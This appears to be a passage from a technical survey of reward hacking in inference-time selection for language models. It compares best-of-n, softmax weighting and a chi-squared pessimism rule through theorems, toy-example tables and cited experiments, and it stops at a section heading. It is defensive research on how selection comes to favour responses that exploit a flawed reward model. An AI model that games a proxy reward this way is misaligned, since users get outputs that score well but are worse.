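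Large gains are hard to reach with any selection of this kind when responses are long. Verdun and colleagues consider a response with m independent parts, where the reward is the average of the parts' rewards. This average varies less as m grows, so the number of samples best-of-n needs for a given gain grows exponentially with m. Selecting each part separately avoids this, but the reward model must then score every part.

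In *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, Rowan and Khisti (2026) apply soft best-of-n to one reasoning step at a time. Small models draft the candidate steps to save computation, and the rule multiplies each softmax weight by the ratio of the large model's probability for that step to the draft model's. They prove that with several draft models, dividing by the average of the draft models' probabilities gives the tightest bound in their analysis. They set the temperature at 0.05, following earlier work. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound above is useless at that temperature for any practical n, so support for such settings has to come from experiments.

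All these theorems concern closeness to a policy built from the proxy reward. Verdun and colleagues also bound how far soft best-of-n falls short of the tilted policy in expected reward, but this too is the proxy reward. If the reward model gives exploits the highest scores, a larger n brings soft best-of-n closer to a policy that favours exploits.

### The toy example with a fixed temperature

The toy example shows what the tilted policy does with true reward. The figures below are for the limit of large n.

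| τ | Chance of ordinary | Chance of excellent | Chance of exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.925 | 0.983 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.268 | 0.494 | 0.847 | 0.352 | 0.458 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.485 | 0.663 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.142 | 0.069 | 0.522 | 0.453 | 0.639 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.589 |

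At τ = 0.2 the exploit keeps 14% of the probability, and the expected true reward is 0.485. Best-of-n reaches 0.595 at its best setting, n = 12, but its true reward falls towards zero as n grows further. The softmax rule's true reward levels off, and at n = 100 it is about 0.49, compared with 0.292 for best-of-n.

With a fixed temperature τ and scores between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as under π_ref, however large n is. Aminian and colleagues use this to show that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log(n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−1/τ))), which never exceeds 1/τ. The corresponding bound for best-of-n, log n, grows without limit.

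No temperature does as well as tuned best-of-n in this example. The best temperature, about 0.19, gives 0.486. Softmax weights leave too much probability on low-reward responses. At τ = 0.2, the tilted policy returns an ordinary response 18% of the time, compared with 1.4% for best-of-12. The exploit's share is similar, at 14% for the tilted policy and 11% for best-of-12. Softmax sampling therefore loses a good deal of quality by choosing worse responses among those that the reward model scores correctly.

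A badly chosen τ can be as harmful as a badly chosen n. At τ = 0.05, 92% of the outputs are exploits. Once τ is right, however, n no longer needs tuning with the softmax rule, and drawing more samples does no serious harm.

### The adversarial interpretation

KL regularization has another justification, which is about errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximizing a regularized reward is equivalent to playing against an adversary who may alter the reward within certain limits. For the KL penalty and a single choice of response, the result is

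max_π [E_π[r̂] − τ · KL(π‖π_ref)] = max_π min_Δ E_π[r̂ − Δ],

where Δ(y) is the amount the adversary subtracts from the score of y. The adversary may use any Δ for which

E_{y∼π_ref}[e^(Δ(y)/τ)] ≤ 1.

If the reward model's actual error, Δ = r̂ − r, meets this condition, the true reward of any policy is at least its proxy reward minus τ times its KL divergence. The tilted policy has the highest such lower bound, τ · log Z. A higher temperature permits larger errors but reduces this bound.

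The adversary's best reply to the tilted policy is to change the scores until every response has the same reward. In the toy example at τ = 0.2, that reward is 0.47. The adversary lowers the exploit's score by 0.53, the excellent response's by 0.33 and the good one's by 0.13, and raises the ordinary one's by 0.27. These discounts depend only on the scores, so a response that fully deserves its high score loses almost as much as an exploit with a slightly higher score.

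Real errors may not meet the condition, and the errors in the toy example don't. The error there is zero for 99% of responses and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.99 + 0.01·e⁵, or 2.47. In general, the condition fails whenever a reward model overrates some responses and underrates none.

Subtracting a constant from every score fixes this without changing the selection probabilities, but it lowers the floor by the same amount. Here the constant has to be 0.2 · log 2.47, about 0.18, which leaves a floor of 0.29. A random response from the reference policy has a higher expected true reward, 0.322, so the guarantee is correct but useless at this temperature. At τ = 0.5 the floor is 0.35, slightly above the expected true reward of a random response.

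The condition would be hard to check for a real reward model. At τ = 0.2, an error of 1 counts 148 times as much in the average as a correct score, so the result can depend on a few rare errors that spot checks easily miss. Ichihara and colleagues did not test whether their reward models met the condition. They suggest that errors outside the permitted set may explain why their KL rule performed poorly.

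Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Errors are heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If the heavy tail consists of overestimates, the average in the adversary's condition is infinite at every temperature. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward rise without limit.

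To see which case is realistic, they used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best ones were so improbable under the language model that using them just 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the reward by 0.03.

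This is reassuring about extreme scores, but it doesn't show that best-of-n is safe, because best-of-n would never draw sequences that improbable. The danger comes from errors that turn up once in a hundred or a thousand draws, which can do harm without being extreme. In the toy example, every score lies between 0 and 1, so the errors are as light-tailed as possible, and best-of-n still fails. The independence assumption is false there, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds for real reward models.

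### When smoothing helps and when it costs

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n against a policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

Regret ≤ √ε_τ · (√C_r̂ + √C_r) + √(2 · log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/n)) + τ · log C_r.

C_r̂ is 1 divided by the probability that π_ref produces a response with the top proxy reward, and C_r is the same for the top true reward. The first term measures the loss from the reward model's errors, the second the effect of having too few samples, and the third the loss from choosing at random with softmax weights instead of always taking the sample with the highest proxy reward.

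The error measure is

ε_τ = τ · log E_{y∼π_ref}[e^((r̂(y) − r(y))²/τ)].

At very high temperatures τ, ε_τ equals the mean squared error. As τ falls, large errors count for more, and at τ = 0 only the largest squared error matters. In the toy example, ε_τ rises from 0.01 at a very high temperature to 0.18 at τ = 0.2 and 1 at τ = 0.

Best-of-n has the same bound with τ = 0, so the third term disappears but the largest error counts in full. Smoothing improves the bound when it reduces the first term by more than τ · log C_r. This is likely when a reward model is accurate on average but very wrong about a few responses.

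If the reward model makes no errors, the first term vanishes and softness only lowers the true reward. If the exploits in the toy example really were worth their score of 1, best-of-n would approach a true reward of 1 as n grew, while soft best-of-n at τ = 0.2 would level off at 0.625.

The bound is a guide to these tradeoffs, but it may be a poor estimate of actual performance. For the original toy example with large n, it is 15 for best-of-n and 7.0 for soft best-of-n at τ = 0.2, although regret can't exceed 0.8. The actual regrets approach 0.8 and 0.315. The bounds rank the rules correctly here, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee lower regret.

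Aminian and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts from AttaQ, a dataset of questions meant to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o's harmlessness ratings served as the true reward. With a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, ArmoRM, selection did not lead to reward hacking. With a weaker one, Beaver, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softmax selection reduced the decline. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment covered only one small language model and one kind of task. The researchers also gave GPT-4o inconsistent instructions, defining scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then asking for 1, 2 or 3.

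In a larger test, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the scoring simulator but not into the one in which the robot acted. They ran 600 episodes per setting and tried four temperatures, expressed relative to the typical spread of the scores.

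| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-n | Violations, soft | Best-performing τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 1/16 of spread |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 1/8 of spread |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 1/2 of spread |

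Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes. Soft selection roughly doubled the benefit of choosing among candidates in the first two cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gain of about 4 points is only one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent, and because the table shows temperatures that did well on those same episodes. No single temperature was best for both measures under every error.

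Soft selection may have compensated for a limitation of the score as well as for the errors that the researchers introduced into the arm models. The score covered only the next five steps, so even a perfect prediction was an imperfect measure of success over a whole task. With an error-free simulator, best-of-n completed 49.8% of tasks safely, less than soft selection achieved with either faulty arm model.

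### Adjusting the reference model as well

Wang and colleagues extend soft best-of-n with a second setting, α, which changes the temperature of the reference policy. The target becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · e^(r̂(y)/τ).

With α = 1 this is the tilted policy. A larger α favours responses that the language model finds probable, while α = 0 ignores its probabilities altogether. The candidates still come from π_ref, so the rule gives each a softmax weight of

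e^((α − 1) · log π_ref(y) + r̂(y)/τ).

This brings back the log-probability bonus from the KL version of regularized best-of-n, but its strength is now set from data and can be negative. The same formula can combine any number of language models and reward models. It adds up their log-probabilities and scores, each multiplied by its own weight, and subtracts log π_ref(y) once because the candidates were drawn from π_ref. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP).

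1. For each of a few hundred prompts, draw n candidates and obtain their true rewards.
2. Compute every model's score for every candidate.
3. Start with all weights equal to 1.
4. Calculate the average true reward that softmax selection would achieve with the current weights, optionally minus a penalty on large weights.
5. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises this value, and repeat.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tunes τ alone on labelled data, which corresponds to fixing α at 1 and allowing only positive weights on the proxy.

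The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. Wang and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-1.5, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could vary. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. LLaVA was right 63.4% of the time when they sampled its answers and 66.1% when they took its most probable answer. The calibrated combination was generally more accurate than either model alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly that of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, because the answer it scored highest was more likely to be wrong than a random one.

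The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without a reward model. One of four small language models generated the candidates, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token, which avoids favouring short text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,119 problems not used for calibration, averaged over n from 20 to 200. "Hard SLOP" returns the candidate with the highest weighted score instead of choosing at random, and "Best-of-n" is the best-performing of several versions that use one model's score or an unweighted sum.

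| Model generating the candidates | Single sample | Best-of-n | SLOP | Hard SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Hard selection beat random selection in every row, so the improvement over best-of-n came from better weights, and randomness reduced it. The regret analysis would suggest this result, because softness adds more regret than it removes once calibration has made the score more reliable.

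Much of the gain also came from Phi-3.5, the strongest model. When Gemma generated the candidates, calibration gave Phi-3.5 a weight of 33.9 and Gemma a weight of almost zero. The resulting 62.8% is still far below the 81.5% that Phi-3.5 achieves with a single sample, so anyone able to run Phi-3.5 would do better to generate the answers with it. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidates, SLOP was no better than best-of-n.

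Adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate this effect for questions with two possible answers, assuming the models' scores follow bell curves. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, four with independent errors would reach 98%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, four would reach 90%, and no number of such models could exceed 92%.

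Khattar and colleagues tried the same kind of calibration on the robot, fitting one weight for safety and one for progress. On a group of tasks where best-of-n had shown clear reward hacking, calibration raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across all 57 held-out tasks, it raised the safe completion rate only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm responded too strongly. When the arm responded too weakly, it lowered safe completion and increased violations. They used the same pair of weights for every task and fitted it to maximize the simulator's short-range score, which is itself a proxy for success on the whole task.

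## Chi-squared pessimism by rejection sampling

Softmax weights grow exponentially with the score, so they tend either to favour exploits heavily or to leave too much probability on ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues instead use weights that are zero below a cut-off score and rise linearly above it. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty. They prove that its worst-case regret in expected reward is the lowest possible up to a constant factor, and that this guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

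### What any selection rule can achieve

The proofs use what Huang and colleagues call the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, an algorithm can access the reference and reward models only by drawing responses from π_ref and looking up each response's proxy reward and its probability under π_ref. The framework measures the computation an algorithm uses by the number of draws. Best-of-n fits this framework but doesn't use the probabilities.

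The framework measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on the model's normal output:

ε² = E_{y∼π_ref}[(r̂(y) − r(y))²].

This error and the coverage C are both defined for a single prompt, so a reward model that is accurate on average may still have a large ε on some prompts. In the toy example, ε² is 0.01, so ε = 0.1. All rewards below lie between 0 and 1.

A reward model with a given ε limits every selection rule, however many samples it draws. For any algorithm and any achievable coverage level C of 16 or more, Huang and colleagues construct a true reward, a proxy with error at most ε² and a target policy with coverage at most C for which

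Regret ≥ ¼ · √(Cε²).

An example shows where √(Cε²) comes from. If a set of responses makes up 4% of the model's output, a mean squared error of ε² = 0.01 allows the proxy to be wrong by 0.5 on every response in the set, because 0.04 · 0.5² = 0.01. A target that returns only these responses has C = 25, so √(Cε²) is also 0.5. If the proxy underrates the whole set by 0.5, a selection rule cannot detect the error, even with more samples, because the proxy also underrates any new responses from the set.

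### Why even the best n leaves a larger error

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that once n is at least of order C · log(1/ε),

Regret ≲ C · log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²),

where ≲ means "at most a constant times".

The first term is the loss from having too few samples. A rule that used the same n draws to imitate the target policy would fail with probability about C/n, ignoring the logarithm. Best-of-n always returns a response with at least as high a proxy reward as this rule would, so its loss in proxy reward is no larger. The second term is the loss from reward hacking, which grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under π_ref.

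Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret bound for best-of-n is then of order (Cε²)^(1/3). For a fixed C, this bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for any rule shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore reduces the lower bound by a factor of 100, but the best-of-n bound by a factor of only about 22.

A better proof could not remove this gap. Huang and colleagues consider an endless list of ever rarer responses. Each is a quarter as likely under π_ref as the one before it, but half as likely under the target, up to a maximum density ratio. Roughly 1/n of the target's probability then falls on responses that are more than n times as likely under the target as under π_ref. A rule that selects from n draws can return a response at most n times as often as π_ref does, so it cannot reproduce this share,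 and its regret is at least of order 1/n. A proxy with a squared error of ε² can also overrate a response of probability 1/n by √n · ε, and best-of-n has a good chance of drawing and selecting that response. The two losses are equal when n is about ε^(−2/3), and each is then about ε^(2/3).

Best-of-n does much better when none of the target's density ratios is very large. If C_∞ is the largest ratio, an n of about C_∞ · log(1/ε) gives a regret of order √(C_∞ε²), again ignoring logarithms. C_∞ can be far larger than C, which is an average, but the two are equal when every response is either right or wrong. The best target then returns the correct responses in their natural proportions, so all its nonzero ratios are the same. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why a well-tuned best-of-n was hard to beat in their tests, which checked only final answers. They expect a larger difference on tasks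 such as judging whole proofs.

### The algorithm step by step

InferenceTimePessimism has two settings, the number of samples n and the penalty strength β.

1. Draw n responses from π_ref and compute the proxy reward of each.
2. Find the cut-off θ at which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − θ)/β) over these responses is exactly 1.
3. Draw up to n new responses, one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, r̂(y) − θ)/(1 − θ), and return the first that passes.
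4. If none passes, return one more draw from π_ref.

The quantity in step 2 is the response's weight, which is its target density ratio. A response at or below the cut-off has zero weight. A response with the maximum score of 1 has the largest possible weight, (1 − θ)/β. Step 3 divides each weight by this largest weight to get a probability.

A suitable cut-off always exists, because the average weight falls continuously from infinity to zero as θ rises. Finding it takes little more than sorting the scores. If exactly k responses score above θ, their scores must exceed θ by nβ in total, so θ = (the sum of those scores − nβ)/k. We can start with all n responses and drop the lowest-scoring one at a time, recomputing θ, until θ is below every remaining score.

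The four responses from the section on penalties scored 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90. If β = 0.1, then nβ = 0.4. With all four included, θ would be (2.70 − 0.4)/4 = 0.575, which is above the lowest score. Without the lowest-scoring response, θ is (2.15 − 0.4)/3 = 0.583, which is below the other three scores. Fresh copies of the four responses would then pass with probabilities of 0, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.76. If the four are equally common, the outlier makes up 79% of the accepted responses.

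The average weight is 1, so the rule accepts a draw with average probability β/(1 − θ) and needs (1 − θ)/β draws on average to accept one, which is at most 1 + 1/β. Step 3 therefore usually stops well before n draws if n is several times 1/β.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues saved computation by using the same n responses for both stages. They also returned the best-of-n response, instead of a random one, when all n were rejected. This is common only when n is small compared with 1/β, and with so few samples best-of-n is less prone to reward hacking.

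Like softmax selection, the rule depends on the scale of the scores, so if all the scores double, β must also double to keep the same behavior. Adding the same constant to every score and to the maximum has no effect, because θ rises by the same amount. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, since comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

### Deriving the linear weights

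The rule samples, approximately, from the policy that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r̂(y)] − β · χ²(π‖π_ref).

We can write this objective in terms of the density ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y):

E_{y∼π_ref}[w(y) · r̂(y) − (β/2) · (w(y) − 1)²].

The ratios cannot be negative, and they must average 1 under π_ref so that the probabilities of the new policy add up to 1. Raising w(y) slightly gains r̂(y) in proxy reward and costs β · (w(y) − 1) in penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same number μ for every response with a positive ratio, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Setting r̂(y) − β · (w(y) − 1) = μ and writing θ for μ − β gives

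w(y) = (r̂(y) − θ)/β.

Where this would be negative, the best allowed value is zero. Requiring the ratios to average 1 then determines θ, as calculated in step 2. The objective is concave, so this solution is the global maximum.

The same calculation with a KL penalty gives the softmax weights. The marginal KL penalty grows only with the log of the ratio w(y), so a score lead of d multiplies the ratio by e^(d/β), whereas under the chi-squared penalty it adds d/β to the ratio.

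### Why chi-squared protects against squared error

A reward model's accuracy on normal output matters only if it carries over to the responses that selection returns. The density ratio converts an average under one policy into an average under the other, so

E_{y∼π}|r̂ − r| = E_{y∼π_ref}[w · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √(E_{y∼π_ref}[w²]) · √(E_{y∼π_ref}[(r̂ − r)²]) = √(C(π) · ε²).

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the averages of the two squares. The last step holds because the average of w² under π_ref equals the average of w under π, which is C(π) by definition. Since C(π) = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π_ref), limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits how much the proxy can overrate a policy.

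This bound can be quite tight. For best-of-100 in the toy example, C(π) is 43, so the bound on the average error is √(43 · 0.01), or 0.66. The actual gap between expected proxy reward and expected true reward is 0.63.

A small KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Suppose that π_ref returns a worthless response with a probability of one in a million, and that the proxy gives this response a reward of 1 but is correct elsewhere. Then ε = 0.001. A policy that returns this response 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π_ref, has an average error of 0.1, which is a hundred times ε. Its KL divergence is 1.06, about the same as the usual formula gives for best-of-7, but its chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. The KL guarantee in the previous section avoided this problem by restricting the average of an exponential of the error, which is a much stronger requirement than a small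 squared error.

The KL penalty also makes exact sampling slow. Rejection sampling needs, on average, as many draws as the largest density ratio it has to allow for. With scores between 0 and 1, that ratio can approach e^(1/β) under KL, but is at most 1 + 1/β under chi-squared. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million draws for KL and 21 for chi-squared.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compare the two penalties in a small example with four possible responses. An adequate response, with a true reward of 0.5, makes up half of the model's output, and a worthless one makes up nearly all the rest. The other two are very rare, and one has a true reward of 1 while the other is worthless. If neither rare response appears in the training data, the reward model may give each the other's score, so that the worthless one gets the highest score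 of all four.

Suppose each rare response has probability 0.5%, so ε = 0.1 as in the toy example. The natural target is the policy that always returns the adequate response, because its coverage value is only 2. At β = 0.1, the KL policy returns the worthless rare response 60% of the time and has a regret of 0.30. The chi-squared policy returns it 3.5% of the time and has a regret of 0.02.

However, the same β may not be equally strict for both penalties, and a stronger penalty helps KL here. The KL policy's lowest regret is 0.08, at β around 0.22, while the chi-squared policy's lowest is 0.01. This example therefore doesn't show that KL always fails. To show that, Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction, in which no value of β gives the KL penalty a comparable guarantee.

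### The regret bound

For InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues prove that if n is at least of order (1/β) · log(1/(βε)), then

Regret ≲ √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage of whichever target policy we choose for comparison.

The argument is short if we assume that the algorithm samples exactly from the chi-squared policy π_β. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected proxy reward of π. The regret is the sum of three differences:

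- J(π_target) − Ĵ(π_target), the amount by which the proxy underrates the target. By Cauchy–Schwarz, it is at most √(Cε²).
- Ĵ(π_target) − Ĵ(π_β), the target's advantage in proxy reward. Because π_β maximizes proxy reward minus the penalty, this is at most (β/2) · (C − C(π_β)).
- Ĵ(π_β) − J(π_β), the amount by which the proxy overrates the selected policy. It is at most √(C(π_β) · ε²), which in turn is at most (β/2) · C(π_β) + ε²/(2β).

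Adding these up cancels C(π_β) and leaves √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β). The penalty on the selected policy offsets the part of the reward model's error that grows with distance from π_ref. A KL penalty doesn't give this cancellation, because it can be far smaller than the error it needs to offset.

The third step also explains why Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic. It implies that the true reward of any policy π is at least

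Ĵ(π) − (β/2) · C(π) − ε²/(2β).

The chi-squared policy maximizes this lower bound, so it is the best choice if we assume the errors are as harmful as a given squared error allows.

In the regret bound, the term βC accounts for regret from too much caution and ε²/β for regret from too little. The two terms are equal at β = ε/√C, where the bound is of order √(Cε²). This matches the lower bound for all selection rules up to a constant. Best-of-n cannot match it in general, even with the ideal n. At this β, the method needs about √C/ε samples. Huang and colleagues also prove that some problems need about 1/ε samples whatever the algorithm, so there is little room to save computation. Best-of-n reaches its weaker guarantee with slightly fewer samples, about ε^(−2/3) for a fixed C.

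The ideal β depends on ε and C, and users normally know neither. The bound also covers only expected reward, and Sriraman and Block show that the method can perform poorly when measured by win rate.

### What scaling-monotonic means

Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotonic because n does not appear on the right-hand side of its regret bound. For a fixed β, the bound holds for every n above the required minimum, so a user can draw as many samples as the available compute allows and tune only β. The bound for best-of-n, by contrast, contains √(nε²), which grows without limit as n increases.

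The term can apply even when performance falls as n grows. Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote that performance may decay if the algorithm starts out better than the bound, but that it never drops below the level the bound guarantees.

The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that β is only 0.005 and that the algorithm returns the best-of-n response when nothing passes. With the exact cut-off for this β, 12 draws all fail 79% of the time. The algorithm therefore behaves much like best-of-n, except that it falls back only when the draws contain no exploit, since an exploit always passes. Its expected true reward is about 0.60. With 100 draws, it accepts a response in the first pass much more often, and the expected true reward is 0.44. As n grows further, the expected true reward levels off at 0.384, a fall of more than a third, whereas that of best-of-n would continue towards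 zero.

Huang and colleagues saw a small dip of this kind in their experiments when β was small, and they attribute it to the best-of-n fallback. With β tuned, accuracy otherwise hardly declined as n grew.

### The toy example at different strengths

The lowest cut-off that excludes ordinary responses is their proxy reward, so we can set θ = 0.2. Good responses, excellent responses and exploits exceed it by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the matching strength is β = 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.04 · 0.6 + 0.01 · 0.8 = 0.132. The acceptance probabilities are 0 for an ordinary response, 0.5 for a good one, 0.75 for an excellent one and 1 for an exploit. The rule needs about six draws on average, and it rejects all of 32 draws only 0.3% of the time.

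The table gives the results for large n at this and other strengths.

| β | θ | Chance of ordinary | Chance of excellent | Chance of exploit | Average draws | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.168 | 0.515 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 2.3 | 0.395 |
| 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.238 | 0.134 | 0.043 | 4.3 | 0.505 |
| 0.132 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.182 | 0.061 | 6.1 | 0.600 |
| 0.05 | 0.473 | 0.000 | 0.261 | 0.105 | 10.5 | 0.589 |
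| 0.02 | 0.573 | 0.000 | 0.453 | 0.213 | 21.3 | 0.563 |
| 0.005 | 0.740 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 52.0 | 0.384 |

The highest value at any strength here is 0.600, at β = 0.132. Softmax selection reached 0.486 at its best temperature, where it still returned an ordinary response about 15% of the time and an exploit more than twice as often as the chi-squared rule does. The linear rule can drop ordinary responses completely while giving exploits only a modest advantage over good ones.

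Best-of-n reached 0.595 at n = 12, so the chi-squared rule hardly improves on it when both are ideally tuned. The theory predicts a close result, because a policy that always returns an excellent response has C = C_∞ = 25. In practice, though, drawing 1,000 samples would ruin best-of-n but not the chi-squared rule.

The chi-squared rule also tolerates a poor choice of β fairly well. Reducing β from 0.132 to 0.02 lowers the true reward by 0.037, while reducing the softmax temperature by a smaller factor, from 0.2 to 0.05, lowers the true reward by 0.426, from 0.485 to 0.059.

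The theory's formula for β is ε/√C. With the excellent response as the target, this gives 0.1/5 = 0.02, and the expected true reward is 0.563. The formula misses the best setting because it minimizes a worst-case bound rather than the actual regret. At β = 0.02, the bound is 1.0 with the constants from the short proof, while the actual regret is 0.24. A less ambitious target, which returns good and excellent responses in their natural proportions, leads to a better β. Its coverage value is 3.4, so the formula gives β = 0.054, and the expected true reward is 0.590.

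Cauchy–Schwarz gives a more useful guarantee in this example if we apply it directly to the selected policy. At β = 0.05, the expected proxy reward is 0.694 and C(π_β) is 4.4, so the expected true reward must be at least 0.694 − √(4.4 · 0.01), or about 0.48. This floor is well above the 0.322 of a random draw and also higher than the 0.29 and 0.35 that the KL guarantee gave. A user would need an estimate of ε to calculate it, but not an estimate of C for some ideal target.

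Pessimism hurts when the high scores are correct. If the exploits were worth 1, the chi-squared rule at β = 0.132 would stay at 0.661, far below the limit of 1 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this with ArmoRM, their strongest reward model. On one maths problem they examined closely, no wrong answer scored as high as the best correct ones, so best-of-n would almost always be right with enough samples, and pessimism could only lower accuracy.

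At every strength in the table, the rule raises the probability of an exploit by a larger factor than the probability of an excellent response, because the exploit scores higher. The rule limits the damage only while exploits are rare.

### Origins in model training

The chi-squared penalty was first a training method. The 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues applies it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward that the fine-tuned model π implicitly assigns to y, and it adjusts π until differences in this reward predict the annotators' choices. The new method, χPO, changes the implicit reward to

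β · [π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

For large ratios the first term dominates, so a response needs a much higher reward before training makes it many times more likely.

χPO needs the logarithm because a pure chi-squared policy gives zero probability to every response below the cut-off, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. Adding a KL penalty, however weak, keeps all the probabilities above zero, and the guarantee for χPO holds for any positive weight on the logarithm up to 1. InferenceTimePessimism starts from known scores, so it can leave the logarithm out.

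With m preference comparisons, the regret of χPO against a target policy is of order √(C/m), where C is the coverage coefficient of that target alone. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, which may be enormous. Both results assume that the model can represent the ideal policy, and the constant in χPO's bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

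Whether to apply the penalty in training or in selection depends partly on compute. A model trained with the penalty needs only one draw per response, but changing β means training again. InferenceTimePessimism can use a different β for every prompt, but it needs extra draws for each response.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the same penalty from a different starting point. They study reinforcement learning in general, where each action an agent takes affects the situations it faces later. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive roughly as humans do, but maximizing it can make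 commutes longer.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. When the agent's only choice is a single response, Cauchy–Schwarz gives a bound of this kind:

J(π) − J(π_ref) ≥ (σ_r/ρ) · [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref))/σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · (C(π) − 1))].

Here ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses, and σ_r and σ_r̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is the largest part of that gain that could be spurious. In the toy example, ρ is 0.88 despite the exploits. At β = 0.132, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.51, and the actual true reward is 0.600.

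When a policy takes a series of actions, it also matters which distributions the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This detects cases where small changes in individual actions lead the agent to entirely new situations. For a single response to a fixed prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

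The experiments tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. Penalizing occupancy measures led to a higher true reward than penalizing action probabilities in all four environments. Chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. These results support using chi-squared, but they are only indirect evidence about selecting from a fixed set of samples, because the experiments involved training with an estimated penalty.

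## Sampling from the top fraction of scores

The chi-squared rule's guarantee assumes that every response has a numerical true reward and that the proxy is close to it on average. Sriraman and Block need only the order of the true rewards. They judge selection rules by win rate and the reward model by how often it puts two responses in the wrong order. They arrive at a simpler rule, which ranks the n responses by score and returns a random one from the top of the ranking.

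### The case for win rate

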